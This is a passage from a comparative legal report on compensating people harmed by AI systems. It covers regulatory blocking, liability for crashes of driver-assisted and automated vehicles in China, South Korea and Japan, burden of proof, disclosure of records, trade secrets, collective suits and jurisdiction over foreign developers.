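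A more serious problem is how much officials can decide by themselves. Indonesia's Regulation 5 prohibits any material that "disturbs society" and public order, a phrase that could cover a fake nude or an accurate report of police violence. The ministry interprets the phrase, investigates the company and orders the block without needing a judge's approval. During protests in Papua in 2019, the government slowed and then cut off mobile internet access. The Jakarta administrative court ruled in June 2020, about nine months after the protests, that this was unlawful.

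The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reports that Indonesia's ministry blocked 2,737,962 items of "negative content" in 2025. About 76 percent concerned online gambling. An outsider cannot judge from the total alone how many of the other 650,000 or so were lawful. Malaysia's section 233 raises a similar concern. Prosecutors used it in 2021 to charge Heidy Quah, an activist for refugees, over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre.

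The Grok case is a relatively strong one for letting regulators order changes to a service or block it, for the same reason that short removal deadlines suit intimate images better than defamation. With defamation, a minister who complains about a chatbot's answer on his finances may be the victim of a falsehood, or he may want to suppress an accurate answer. If his government controls the provider's access to the country, the provider has good reason to make the model refuse questions about him in either case.

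A legislature could keep blocks fast but limit the regulator's discretion by allowing an emergency block for a fixed period, perhaps seven days, and requiring a judge to approve any extension. It could also require the regulator to publish the technical findings behind a block. The woman in Surabaya would then have evidence that the tool lacked a filter, which would be hard for her to produce herself.

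Regulators could go further and make a compensation fund a condition of restoring access, since a company is likely to concede most while its service is offline. But officials would then decide compensation in private negotiations, and a company with powerful friends might pay less. It would be safer for a statute to fix who qualifies and how much they receive, and to let victims who reject the payment go to court.

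## Accidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles

Road traffic law already gives crash victims much of what victims of other AI systems lack. Owners generally have to insure a car before anyone drives it, so there is usually some money to pay a claim. Police investigate serious crashes, and many cars have event recorders that store speed, braking and steering data from the seconds around an impact. A pedestrian hit by a car because of faulty software therefore starts in a stronger position than the triage patient, even if neither can explain the software's mistake.

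However, legislators designed these arrangements for human drivers. In China, traffic police inspect the scene and write an accident report that usually names a driver as responsible, according to Tu Yinghao's *道交法修订草案迎审议* (2026), a report in National Business Daily. When software was steering, the police also need data from the manufacturer, and the companies that supplied the sensors and the code may also be at fault.

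### Who is driving?

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car can drive without anyone ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions.

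The important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human drives with the car's assistance. From Level 3 up, the system is driving, so it makes little sense to look for the driver's mistake, as the law professor Zheng Zhifeng told China Youth Daily.

Most disputes in China concern driver assistance because automated cars are still rare. Zhao Wei, Cui Fucheng and Liu Chuntao (2026) write that Level 2 driver assistance is spreading quickly across all price ranges, while Level 3 has only received its first approvals and Level 4 is being tried in taxis and delivery vehicles. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for trials, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

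A crash in Anhui province in March 2025 showed how little time a supervising driver may have to react. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour with its driver-assistance system on when it approached roadworks. According to data Xiaomi published, the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took control about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier within seconds. Three young women died. AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026) reports that the government tightened its safety rules after a high-profile crash in March 2025.

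### China: suing the driver and the manufacturer together

Suppose a driver in Chengdu turns on his car's assistance system and looks at his phone. The system fails to recognise a pedestrian on a crossing, and the car hits her. Her losses are RMB 1 million (about $140,000). She did nothing wrong, and the court attributes 60 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 40 percent to a defect in the car.

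The SPC Opinions include an article on such accidents. Ranran's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), which quotes the drafters' commentary, explains that courts must apply the existing rules for ordinary vehicles until legislators write special ones. The court first divides responsibility among the people and vehicles in the accident. It then divides responsibility within each side, which for the car means deciding whether the driver, the manufacturer or both should ultimately pay.

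The article allows the pedestrian to claim from the driver and from the manufacturer or seller in the same lawsuit. It refers to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which applies when separate wrongs combine to cause the same harm. If the court can determine each defendant's share, each pays its own, so the driver owes RMB 600,000 and the manufacturer RMB 400,000. If it cannot, each owes RMB 500,000.

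She must still prove a defect. If she can't, the manufacturer owes nothing and the driver owes the full million. The equal division applies only when the size of each share is uncertain, so a court can't make the manufacturer pay half merely because nobody knows whether the software failed.

The drafters argue that the joint claim helps victims most when the driver has no money and too little insurance. It does give the pedestrian a solvent defendant, but the manufacturer owes only its own share. If the driver is penniless and uninsured, the pedestrian recovers only RMB 400,000 of her RMB 1 million loss. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the manufacturer. The Opinions mention Article 1172 "and other provisions", and Article 1171 does impose joint and several liability when each wrong was enough by itself to cause all the harm. In Chengdu neither wrong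 was enough, since an attentive driver or working software would have prevented the accident.

The Opinions apply this rule for dividing liability only to driver assistance. Zhang Li, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that an automated car has no driver to share the liability, although the person inside might still have some duty to supervise the vehicle. Zhang thinks the court had little experience to draw on because almost no automated cars were on the road outside tests and demonstrations.

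### The driving data

To divide responsibility, the court needs to know what the system detected, what warnings it gave and when the driver touched the controls. Under the Opinions, the court can require the manufacturer, seller, operator or anyone else who controls the data to supply true and complete records of the event, to the extent the case requires.

This power is especially important because of the rule on shares. If a defect was 80 percent responsible for a loss of RMB 1 million, the manufacturer owes RMB 800,000 when the log is complete, but only RMB 500,000 when the log is missing and the court divides the loss equally. A manufacturer that was only 10 percent responsible would want to produce the log, because doing so would save it RMB 400,000. A judge should therefore be suspicious when a manufacturer can't produce data that would normally exist. Ji Xuehong, who heads an automotive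 research centre at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that the party with more information should bear more of the burden of proof (reported in Liu Xi's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026)).

Under the Opinions, a manufacturer can't escape liability just because the driver was formally in charge. But an assistance system that switches itself off a second before impact is not automatically defective, because a system that meets a situation it can't handle has to return control at some point. The pedestrian's lawyer would have to show that the system should have recognised the danger earlier, warned the driver more clearly or kept braking while he reacted. Liu's headline is therefore too optimistic in announcing the end of "last-moment buck-passing", in which the system switches off and leaves the driver to take the blame.

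New technical standards may make defects easier to prove. China's mandatory national standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the country's Product Quality Law, a product that fails to meet a mandatory safety standard is defective, so a claimant could compare the car with the standard instead of arguing about what reasonable software would do. Cars built before that date will be harder to judge this way.

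### Exaggerated advertising

The driver in Chengdu might say that he looked at his phone because the advertisements had called his car self-driving. The Opinions let consumers claim from manufacturers and sellers that mislead them about a vehicle's level of automation, intelligence, performance or purpose. If the company committed fraud, the buyer can seek an additional three times the price paid under the Consumer Protection Law. A driver who bought an assistance package for RMB 12,000 could seek another RMB 36,000.

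This claim belongs to the buyer, so the pedestrian can't use it. The advertisements could still help her show that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings and should bear a larger share. They would help the driver less in a dispute with her, because he had a duty to watch the road regardless of how the car was advertised. Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told National Business Daily that companies should not describe anything below Level 3 as automated driving.

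### The driver who moved to the passenger seat

The SPC had already dealt with the criminal side of this duty. In September 2025 a man surnamed Wang got into his car after drinking, turned on its Level 2 system and fitted an illegal device that makes the system register an attentive driver. He went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for about 20 minutes before it stopped and blocked the road, but nobody was hurt.

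A court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him RMB 4,000. On 13 February 2026 the SPC published the judgment as guiding case 271, so Chinese courts must take it into account in similar cases. According to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), the rule is that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they activate the system. Under the Opinions, someone who uses an unauthorised accessory to evade the system's monitoring and causes an accident also faces prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

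A driver's full responsibility in criminal law doesn't free the manufacturer from civil liability. If Wang's car had hit someone, the victim could have argued that the manufacturer knew about such devices and should have designed its monitoring to detect them. The manufacturer would have replied that Wang defeated a working safeguard. A court would probably assign most of the loss to Wang, but it could assign the manufacturer a share if the devices were common and easy to detect.

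His insurance would also have mattered. China's compulsory motor insurer must compensate people injured by a drunk driver, up to the policy's limits, and can then recover the money from the driver.

### Shenzhen, Beijing and the national trials

Article 1213 of the Civil Code sets the order of payment for ordinary car accidents in China. The compulsory insurer pays first, a commercial insurer pays next under its policy, and the person liable pays whatever remains. Compulsory insurance pays up to RMB 200,000 per accident, of which only RMB 18,000 is for medical treatment and RMB 2,000 for damaged property. The pedestrian in Chengdu would therefore depend heavily on the driver's commercial policy. If Article 1172 limits the driver's liability to RMB 600,000, the commercial insurer could argue that it doesn't have to cover the manufacturer's share.

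Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, is more favourable to the pedestrian on this point. When the car's side is responsible, the driver compensates the victim. If a fully automated car was running without a driver, its owner or manager compensates the victim. If a defect caused the harm, whoever paid can then claim from the manufacturer or seller. In the example, a driver in Shenzhen would owe the pedestrian RMB 1 million and could recover RMB 400,000 of that. The pedestrian would not have to argue about software unless the driver and his insurer couldn't pay.

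It can still be hard to decide whether a driverless car's side is responsible for an accident. In July 2024, one of Baidu's robotaxis touched a pedestrian in Wuhan who, according to Baidu, was crossing against the light. Under Article 76 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, the car's side pays less if the pedestrian was at fault, and no more than 10 percent if the car's side was not at fault. Software can't be careless in the ordinary sense, but a court can ask whether the car broke a traffic rule or reacted later than a competent driver would have.

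Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles took effect in April 2025, and victims there can rely on the national order of payment. Tu reports that the city is also developing a commercial insurance policy for cars from Level 2 to Level 4, which keeps most of the existing cover for electric cars and adds protection for certain assisted-driving situations and for damage to hardware and software.

The central government's trials of Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which four ministries set up in November 2023, require much more insurance. Each vehicle needs at least RMB 5 million of accident liability cover, according to the investment platform LongPort. The insurer pays up to the limit, and the Road Traffic Safety Law governs liability for any excess. The organisation operating the car pays any part of the excess assigned to the car's side, and can seek to recover the money from a manufacturer, software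 developer or safety operator that was at fault. A safety operator must sit in the driver's seat during the trials, according to the law firm Han Kun. The official guide to the trials also requires manufacturers to have permanent teams for functional safety, data security and software updates, so an investigator should be able to find people and records to consult.

### South Korea: the insurer pays and then recovers

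Under South Korea's Guarantee of Automobile Accident Compensation Act, the person who operates a car for their own benefit, usually its keeper, is liable when it kills or injures someone. If the victim is a pedestrian, the keeper can avoid liability only by proving that neither the keeper nor the driver was careless, that the pedestrian or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction.

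The last condition suits automated driving well. A keeper can't defeat the pedestrian's claim by blaming the software, because a software defect leaves the keeper liable, and so the insurer pays. If a defect in an automated vehicle caused the accident, amendments in force since October 2020 expressly let the insurer recover the money from whoever is legally liable for the defect, normally the manufacturer.

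The same amendments created an accident investigation committee under the transport ministry. Manufacturers must fit automated vehicles with a device that records driving information, keepers must preserve the records, and insurers must notify the committee when they learn of an accident. The committee analyses the records to establish the cause of the accident. The victim, keeper, manufacturer and insurer can request its findings. This addresses the main weakness of recourse, that the insurer would otherwise have to rely on data held by the company it wants to sue.

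The insurer still needs a legal basis for making the manufacturer pay. South Korea's product liability law covers software built into a car, but the manufacturer can raise the usual defences.

### Japan: the same principle, with narrower cover

Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 has nearly the same rule. The person who puts a car into operation for their own benefit is liable for death and injury unless they prove the same three things, including that the car had no defect. In March 2018 a study group at the transport ministry recommended keeping this rule for cars up to Level 4 and helping insurers recover payouts from manufacturers. The group considered making manufacturers contribute to the compulsory insurance scheme or making them directly liable to victims, but preferred the existing rule because it already compensates victims quickly.

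The group also considered what happens when a hacker takes control of a car. If the keeper has taken proper security precautions, the keeper may not be liable, much as with a stolen car, and the government's compensation scheme would then pay the victim. In Vietnam, a patient injured by a hacked surgical robot would probably bear the loss if proper security precautions had been taken.

Japan's compulsory car insurance covers only death and injury, up to 30 million yen (roughly 200,000 dollars) for a death. Owners buy voluntary policies to cover larger claims and property damage. Since 2017, some of these policies have paid victims even when it is unclear whether the owner was liable, so a dispute about software does not delay compensation.

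Police investigate possible offences, and in 2020 the government arranged for a panel at a traffic research institute to study the causes of accidents involving automated vehicles. In October 2023, a small driverless cart run by the town of Eiheiji hit a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the investigation found that the cart's recognition system had been trained on too few pictures of bicycles seen from that position. An insurer could use such a finding to argue that the cart was defective. That argument would be much harder to make if the failure came from a later update, a question that divided METI's experts.

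Japanese courts also hold the driver responsible when the car only assists. In April 2018, a driver fell asleep in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The car accelerated into a group of people who had stopped after an earlier accident, killing Yoshihiro Umeda, a motorcyclist. The Yokohama District Court convicted the driver in 2020 and gave him a suspended prison sentence. His lawyers blamed Autopilot, but the court considered that he should have stopped driving when he became drowsy.

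### Who bears a loss of one million yuan

The table applies these approaches to the pedestrian's loss of RMB 1 million. It assumes that the manufacturer is solvent and, in the last two rows, that the insurance covers the whole loss.

| Rule | Driver or insurer finally bears | Manufacturer finally bears | Pedestrian receives if the driver has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1172, shares of 60 and 40 percent | 600,000 | 400,000 | 400,000, if the driver is uninsured |
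| Article 1172, shares unclear | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000, if the driver is uninsured |
| Insurer pays first and proves the defect | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Insurer pays first and cannot prove the defect | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |

A rule that the insurer pays first is clearly better for the pedestrian. She receives the same amount whether or not anybody can explain the software, and she gets it sooner. What the manufacturer pays depends on whether the insurer then tries to recover a share from it. If experts would cost RMB 150,000, the insurer has good reason to pursue a 40 percent share worth RMB 400,000. After a minor collision with RMB 30,000 of damage, the same percentage is worth only RMB 12,000, so the insurer will probably not pursue it and will raise premiums slightly instead. A defect that causes many small accidents could then cost the manufacturer very little.

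An insurer has an advantage over individual victims because it handles claims from many crashes. If 300 of its customers drive the same model and nine of them hit parked vehicles at night after the same update, the insurer can combine the claims and pay for one investigation. It can also charge more to insure that model, which gives buyers a reason to avoid it even if no court finds a defect.

### The moment of handover

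On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress gave a first reading to a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes rules for automated cars. According to Caixin, the draft needs public consultation, further readings and a majority vote before it can become law.

The draft classes a car as automated, rather than driver-assisted, if its system performs the whole task of driving under the conditions it was designed for. If an automated car broke a traffic rule while the function was active, the manufacturer or importer would be accountable to the police. A company that thought the function had nothing to do with the violation would have to prove it. The Beijing News reports that police could obtain the car's data after an accident. The State Council would write rules for applying compulsory motor insurance to automated cars.

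Responsibility for a traffic violation, such as running a red light, is separate from liability to compensate an injured pedestrian. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told An in *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026) that the draft leaves civil compensation and product liability to later rules. Zhang Li thinks it may be too early to add manufacturers, service operators and system developers to a law written for human drivers.

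Zheng also points out that the draft has no clear rule for the handover from system to person. Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway detects roadworks late and prompts the person to take over. She grabs the wheel three seconds later, and the car hits a barrier one second after that. The automated driving function was off at the moment of impact, although the danger arose while it was on. If responsibility depended only on the moment of impact, she would be to blame, and the manufacturer would benefit from handing over control as soon as a crash became likely. A better rule would take the whole sequence into account and keep the manufacturer responsible until a person has had a realistic amount of time to understand the situation and react. Zhang suggests that the law should also require the car to monitor the person, and to slow down or pull over if she has fallen asleep.

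If the crash injures the driver, motor insurance may not help much. Third-party cover protects people outside the car, and those inside need separate cover for their seats. This made sense when the driver had usually caused the accident. Zhou Yanfang, who heads a research centre at the insurer China Pacific, told National Business Daily that the driver of an automated car can be the victim of the system's error, and that the rules for covering drivers in this position are unclear. Zhou suggests studying whether compulsory insurance should include the driver or the manufacturer's product liability insurance should pay.

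Insurers would have to price that cover with little experience of such accidents. Few Level 3 cars are on the road, software versions change quickly, and Zhou says data from disputed crashes often don't reach insurers. Police and courts could help by sending insurers anonymised findings on what caused each crash, including which software version was running and how long the person had to respond.

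## Proving the case: burden of proof and access to records

Outside road traffic, people harmed by AI can seldom count on a police report or an event recorder. The triage patient depends on records that the provider holds. If she can't get them, a generous liability rule helps her little, because even strict product liability requires her to prove a defect and the harm it caused.

A legislature or court can help a claimant by shifting the burden of proof to the company, by presuming a defect or causation once she has proved some simpler facts, or by ordering the company to disclose its logs, training records and test results. The first two measures determine who loses when evidence is missing, while disclosure may supply that evidence. The EU directive combines disclosure with presumptions.

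### South Korea: presuming a defect

South Korea's Product Liability Act has included a presumption since April 2018, in Article 3-2. The victim has to prove three facts:

1. The harm happened during normal use of the product.
2. Its cause lay in an area that the manufacturer effectively controlled.
3. Such harm does not ordinarily happen unless the product is defective.

If she proves all three, the court presumes that the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it and that the defect caused the harm. She doesn't have to identify the faulty part. The manufacturer can still win by proving that something other than a defect caused the harm, but raising a doubt is not enough.

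The rule grew out of a 2000 Supreme Court judgment about a television that caught fire and exploded in ordinary use. Televisions don't do that unless something is wrong with them, so the owner could win without knowing which component had failed. The same reasoning suits a hospital robot that opens its gripper halfway through a lift. If a nurse had pressed the release button, the manufacturer could prove it with the robot's log, so the presumption also gives it a reason to produce the log.

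The triage kiosk is a harder case. The patient can prove normal use, but the manufacturer will argue that the nurse, whom it doesn't control, decided to send the patient home. It will also argue that heart attacks happen whether or not a kiosk is defective, and that even a good tool misses some of them.

She could answer that last point with the right statistics. Suppose the tool misses 20 of every 100 heart attacks among women without chest pain, and a sound tool would miss only 2. Then 18 of the 20 misses are due to the tool's weakness, and she can argue that a miss like hers does not ordinarily happen without a defect. But probably only the manufacturer has those figures. Korean courts can order a party to produce a document and, if it refuses, can accept the other side's account of what the document contains. But she has to identify the document first, and she may not know that the test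 exists.

### Brazil: reversing the burden

Article 6, VIII of Brazil's Consumer Defence Code allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof in a consumer's favour if the allegation is plausible or the consumer is in a weak position to prove it. A consumer's position may be weak because they lack technical knowledge, information or money. A woman with screenshots of a chatbot's instruction to stop taking her heart medicine could qualify on both grounds.

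The code already makes the supplier prove that its product or service had no defect. The judge's power to reverse the burden of proof therefore matters most for other facts, especially causation. Courts still expect the consumer to bring some initial evidence, such as proof that the conversation took place. The STJ decided in 2011 that a judge should announce the reversal while the company can still gather evidence. A reversal doesn't oblige the company to pay for an expert, but if nobody pays for one and the fact remains unproven, the company loses on that point.

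Reversing the burden of proof on causation can have a large effect. Suppose 100 patients whose heart attacks were missed sue. Prompt treatment would have prevented the lasting damage in 40 of them, but nobody can tell which 40. Under the more-likely-than-not test, none of them receives anything. If the company has to disprove causation, it pays all 100, including the 60 whom prompt treatment would not have helped. Paying each patient 40 percent of her loss would match the harm better, but neither rule does this.

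The rejected job applicant, who is not a consumer, can ask for a similar reallocation under Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A judge can't use that article to impose a burden that is impossible or excessively difficult to meet, so the employer might argue that nobody can explain why a neural network rejected her. But the employer doesn't need to explain the network's calculations. It could run 500 applications through the software twice, with and without a career break, and show the judge whether the results changed. The Senate's AI bill would require judges to reverse the burden of proof under certain conditions.

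### China: court orders and training records

Chinese claimants usually keep the burden of proof, but the SPC Opinions help them obtain evidence. Sun explains that if a party can't collect evidence for objective reasons, the court can collect it or order its preservation. If a company withholds documents or electronic data without good reason, the court may accept the claimant's assertion that this evidence would damage the company's case. Cheng Zijiao, a technology commentator at The Beijing News, thinks the rule's value will depend on how firmly courts apply it.

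Article 17 also requires judges to explain to the parties what they need to prove and to help them complete their evidence. The SPC's adjudication committee made this a duty while revising the draft, according to People's Court Daily. The duty could help a patient without a specialist lawyer, because the judge could suggest that she ask for the tool's error rates by age and sex.

On technical questions, the judge must use lay assessors, appraisers, expert assistants and technical investigators. An expert assistant speaks for the party who hired them, whereas a technical investigator works for the court and advises the judges. Under the SPC's 2019 rules for intellectual property cases, the investigator's written opinion stays confidential. The patient therefore gets neutral expertise without paying for it, but she may have no chance to correct an investigator who misreads the test results.

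The Opinions are much more demanding in copyright cases. Suppose an illustrator finds that an image generator produces her cartoon fox. She must offer preliminary evidence that the picture came from that generator and is substantially similar to her own. If the developer denies infringement, it must then prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates, with scientific support where necessary. Liu Yan reports that the SPC judge Li Jian justified this by saying that outsiders can't obtain the evidence.

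This rule shifts the burden of proof and provides for disclosure. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An that it amounts to compulsory disclosure and lets courts see inside the "black box". Zhao says more cautiously that a developer "may be required" to produce the records, and advises companies to document their training data before anyone sues.

The triage patient has no equivalent rule to rely on. She faces the same opacity as the illustrator and has lost far more, but she has to persuade a judge to use the general powers over evidence. Li's justification would apply equally well to her.

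Victims also need to keep records. When a party offers AI output as evidence, the court considers how the prompts may have influenced it and whether repeated tests give consistent results. Asking a chatbot a neutral question 20 times and getting the false accusation 14 times gives a teacher much better evidence than a single screenshot without the prompt. Missing records can defeat a claim, as they did in September 2025, when the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to copyright in AI-generated material because the claimant lacked complete records of how it was generated (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in *Intellectual Property 2026*).

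A claimant can sometimes prove a defect without the company's internal records. Chambers reports a case from Huaihua, in Hunan province, in which a buyer had relied on advertisements for an electric car's automatic emergency braking, which turned out to have substantial limitations. Despite a warning in the manual that the system could not replace the driver, the court found an unreasonable danger because the system was less safe than consumers could reasonably expect. If the triage kiosk's manufacturer had advertised equal accuracy for men and women, the patient could compare that promise with the kiosk's performance.

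### India and Japan: the ordinary position

In India, the claimant has to prove her case, but two rules in the evidence statute help her a little. A party with special knowledge of a fact must prove it, and a court may presume that evidence a party withholds would have been unfavourable to that party. A judge could use either rule against a provider that won't produce its log, but the claimant must still prove a defect.

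India's consumer commissions can also order a party to produce documents. When goods need testing, a commission can send a sealed sample to a laboratory. This works for physical goods such as a pressure cooker, but nobody can seal a sample of an AI model that runs on the provider's servers and changes every few weeks. The commission would have to order the provider to preserve the version in dispute and let an expert query it.

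In Japan, a claimant must show causation to a high degree of probability, a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1975 medical case. The Product Liability Act has no presumption like South Korea's, though judges can infer a defect from the circumstances. A court can order a company to produce documents, and if the company disobeys, the court may accept the claimant's account of their contents. If she can't describe the contents and has no other way to prove the fact she wanted them to show, the court may accept that fact as true. But companies can withhold documents they wrote solely for internal use, which might include an engineer's memo about missed heart attacks.

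### Where the triage claim fails

The table follows the patient's claim against the provider and assumes that she has the clinic's own record of her visit.

| What she must prove | Her position without help | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranked her as low urgency | The nurse or the clinic's record can confirm it | The provider's log, if the clinic disputes it |
| The tool was defective or the provider careless | She usually fails here, because she has no test results | Disclosure; a reversed burden if no tests exist |
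| A sound tool would have ranked her higher | She has no way to compare the two | Access to the old version; a presumption of causation |
| Earlier treatment would have reduced the damage | Cardiologists can give evidence | A reversed burden if the medical evidence is uncertain |

Even if disclosure helps her prove a defect or carelessness, her claim may still fail on causation. A report that the tool works badly for women doesn't prove that a better tool would have recognised *her* heart attack. An expert could enter her symptoms into a corrected version, but the provider may not have built one. A presumption of causation is most useful here, and it would be fairest to require her to show first that the known weakness affects patients with symptoms like hers.

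All of this depends on the records still existing. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, while a victim generally has three years to sue. Brazil's internet law requires records of access to online services to be kept for six months, while a consumer has five years to claim for an injury. These rules don't necessarily cover the content of a conversation. A patient who waits a year may find that the provider has lawfully deleted the log, so she should ask for a preservation order soon after the injury, even if she doesn't yet know whom to blame.

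### Trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure would expose valuable secrets, and that a competitor could finance a lawsuit to obtain them. According to Quan, China's SPC ruled on 22 August 2025 that training code and databases for AI can be protected as trade secrets. But the defendants in that case lost partly because they could not prove that they had developed their technology independently, which shows that AI companies also depend on access to evidence.

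Courts can protect a secret without withholding the document from the case. Chinese courts keep evidence containing trade secrets out of open hearings, and in intellectual property cases they can make everyone who sees it promise confidentiality. Indian courts sometimes restrict documents to a "confidentiality club" of named lawyers and experts. A Japanese judge can read a disputed document privately before deciding whether the company must produce it. In 2000, Japan's Supreme Court considered a claim over allegedly defective telephone equipment whose maker had refused to produce circuit diagrams. It held that technical information is exempt as a secret only if disclosure threatens to seriously reduce the technology's value and make it hard for the company to keep using it.

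Brazilian courts have been more protective of trade secrets. In its 2014 ruling on credit scoring, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) let consumers ask which data a company had used about them but treated the scoring formula as a business secret. In 2021, a judge at the Superior Labour Court suspended an order for an expert to examine Uber's algorithm in a driver's lawsuit. Under Brazil's data protection law, if a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

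The objection is weak in the triage case. The patient needs the log from one evening, the version number and the error rates for women with similar symptoms, and none of these would let a competitor copy the model. The illustrator's case is harder because a full list of training data could be very useful to a rival, but a neutral expert could search the list for her drawings without showing it to her.

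Confidentiality makes it harder for other victims to prove their cases. If the patient's lawyer has promised not to reveal the error rates, the next patient has to obtain them again. Judges could reduce the problem by publishing the error rates in their judgments and keeping the code secret.

### Who sues over small losses

Even good access to evidence doesn't help someone whose loss is smaller than the cost of using that evidence. If a shopping service's algorithm overcharges 200,000 customers by 15 yuan each, the company gains 3 million yuan, but no customer will hire an expert to recover 15 yuan. The SPC Opinions make businesses liable for harm caused by such unreasonable price discrimination, so the customers have a claim, but they need somebody to bring it for them.

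In Brazil, prosecutors, public defenders, consumer agencies and established consumer associations can bring a collective action. The court first decides whether the company is liable to the group, and each victim then has to prove only their own connection to the harm and how much they lost. If the action fails, people who stayed out of it can generally still sue individually.

In one such action, the consumer association Idec sued ViaQuatro, the operator of a São Paulo metro line, in 2018 over advertising screens with cameras that estimated passengers' emotions, age and gender from their faces. In 2023 an appeal court ordered the company to pay 500,000 reais (about 100,000 dollars) in collective damages. Such damages go to a public fund, so the passengers received nothing, but the award gave companies a reason to avoid covert face analysis.

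Brazilian claimants can also ask for evidence before they sue. In 2020, Idec and other organisations used this procedure against São Paulo's state metro company to obtain documents about a planned facial recognition system, and filed a full collective action two years later. The procedure suits AI disputes because claimants can find out whether they have a case before they risk the cost of a trial.

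In China, prosecutors and consumer associations can bring public-interest suits. Prosecutors generally sue only when no eligible organisation does, and they can sue when a company's unlawful handling of personal data affects many people. The money awarded often doesn't reach victims. In a Guangdong food safety case that Chambers describes, the court ordered two defendants to pay the State Treasury and apologise in a newspaper.

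Such a suit can still help individuals prove their own claims. Under a 2016 SPC interpretation on consumer cases, a consumer harmed by the same conduct can rely on the facts the court found in the public-interest suit, unless the company has strong enough evidence to overturn them. If prosecutors had obtained the shopping service's pricing records and proved the discrimination, a customer would mainly need to show a receipt. Chambers reports that China is looking for ways to encourage consumer associations to bring more public-interest suits, with help from local prosecutors.

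India's Central Consumer Protection Authority can investigate a company, search its premises and seize records. It can also order a recall or refunds and bring complaints before the consumer commissions. In August 2025 it fined the ride-hailing company Rapido one million rupees (about 11,000 dollars) for misleading advertisements and ordered it to pay customers the 50 rupees it had promised for late rides. The authority could use the same powers against a company that uses invented success rates to sell an AI tutor. But it can't assess thousands of separate injuries, so the triage patient would still need her own claim or a joint complaint with others harmed in the same way.

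Japan's certified consumer organisations can recover money for a group, but that procedure excludes compensation for physical injury.

### Counting the cases

No country compared here appears to publish a count of lawsuits over harm caused by AI. The nearest Chinese figure is for disputes over data ownership and transactions. Courts there concluded 908 of these in 2025, up 25.6 percent from the year before, according to Cao (2026), in *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*. That total would not include a claim by someone whom a chatbot had defamed.

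Courts usually classify cases by legal ground, such as defamation, product liability or breach of contract. Searching published judgments for "artificial intelligence" would find some relevant cases and many in which AI was incidental. It would miss disputes that were settled privately or otherwise never reached judgment. The SPC Opinions encourage mediation before trial, which may get a victim paid sooner but leaves no public finding about what went wrong.

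A low count could mean either that AI seldom harms people or that victims can't prove it did. To help tell which, courts could note whether an AI system allegedly caused the harm, whether the claimant asked for the system's records and whether the company produced them. If most claims failed after the company had produced nothing, the rules of evidence would be a more likely explanation for the low count than the safety of the systems.

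## Suing a developer in another country

Most of the countries compared here import their leading AI models, so the company with the most money and the best records is often abroad. In the triage example, both the provider and the developer are foreign. To get money from either, the patient needs a court with jurisdiction over the company and a favourable law. She may also face an agreement to settle disputes elsewhere, and if she wins, she has to collect the money wherever the company has assets.

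If she had an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of the four obstacles, and the chances were independent, she would have about a 41 percent chance of overcoming them all. She would still have to prove that the tool was defective or that somebody was careless.

### A court with power over the company

A court normally has jurisdiction, the power to decide a case, over companies based in its own country, but it needs some other connection to decide a claim against a foreign company. Chinese courts may have jurisdiction if the harm happened in China or the company has property there that the court can seize. Brazilian courts can hear a claim by a consumer who lives in Brazil. Japanese courts can hear an injury claim if the harm occurred in Japan, unless the wrongful act happened abroad and harm in Japan was not ordinarily foreseeable.

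An AI company that sells subscriptions in yen would struggle to argue that harm to a Japanese user was unforeseeable. That argument would be stronger if the company had never offered its model in Japan and the user had reached it through an unauthorised reseller.

### The Kenyan suits against Meta

*Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes three lawsuits in Kenya that show how long a dispute about jurisdiction can last. One challenges the algorithm that recommends posts to Facebook's users, though none concerns a chatbot.

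Daniel Motaung, a South African who reviewed posts for Facebook in Nairobi, sued in May 2022 over his working conditions. He sued both his employer, the contractor Sama, and Meta's American and Irish companies. In March 2023 about 180 other moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta replied that it was a foreign company, did no business in Kenya and employed none of the moderators. The labour court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, but he needed permission to deliver the court papers abroad. He got it in January 2024, 20 months after suing.

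Meta appealed in both cases and lost in September 2024. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal left open whether Meta was present in Kenya. It held that this depended on contested facts that required a full hearing, such as whether Meta ran an online business available there and whether the alleged violations happened there. The moderators' lawyer had cited an Australian appeal ruling that Valve, the owner of Steam, carried on business in Australia because it had many customers there and earned significant revenue from them. If Kenyan judges accept the same reasoning, it could also cover an AI company that sells subscriptions in Kenya without an office there.

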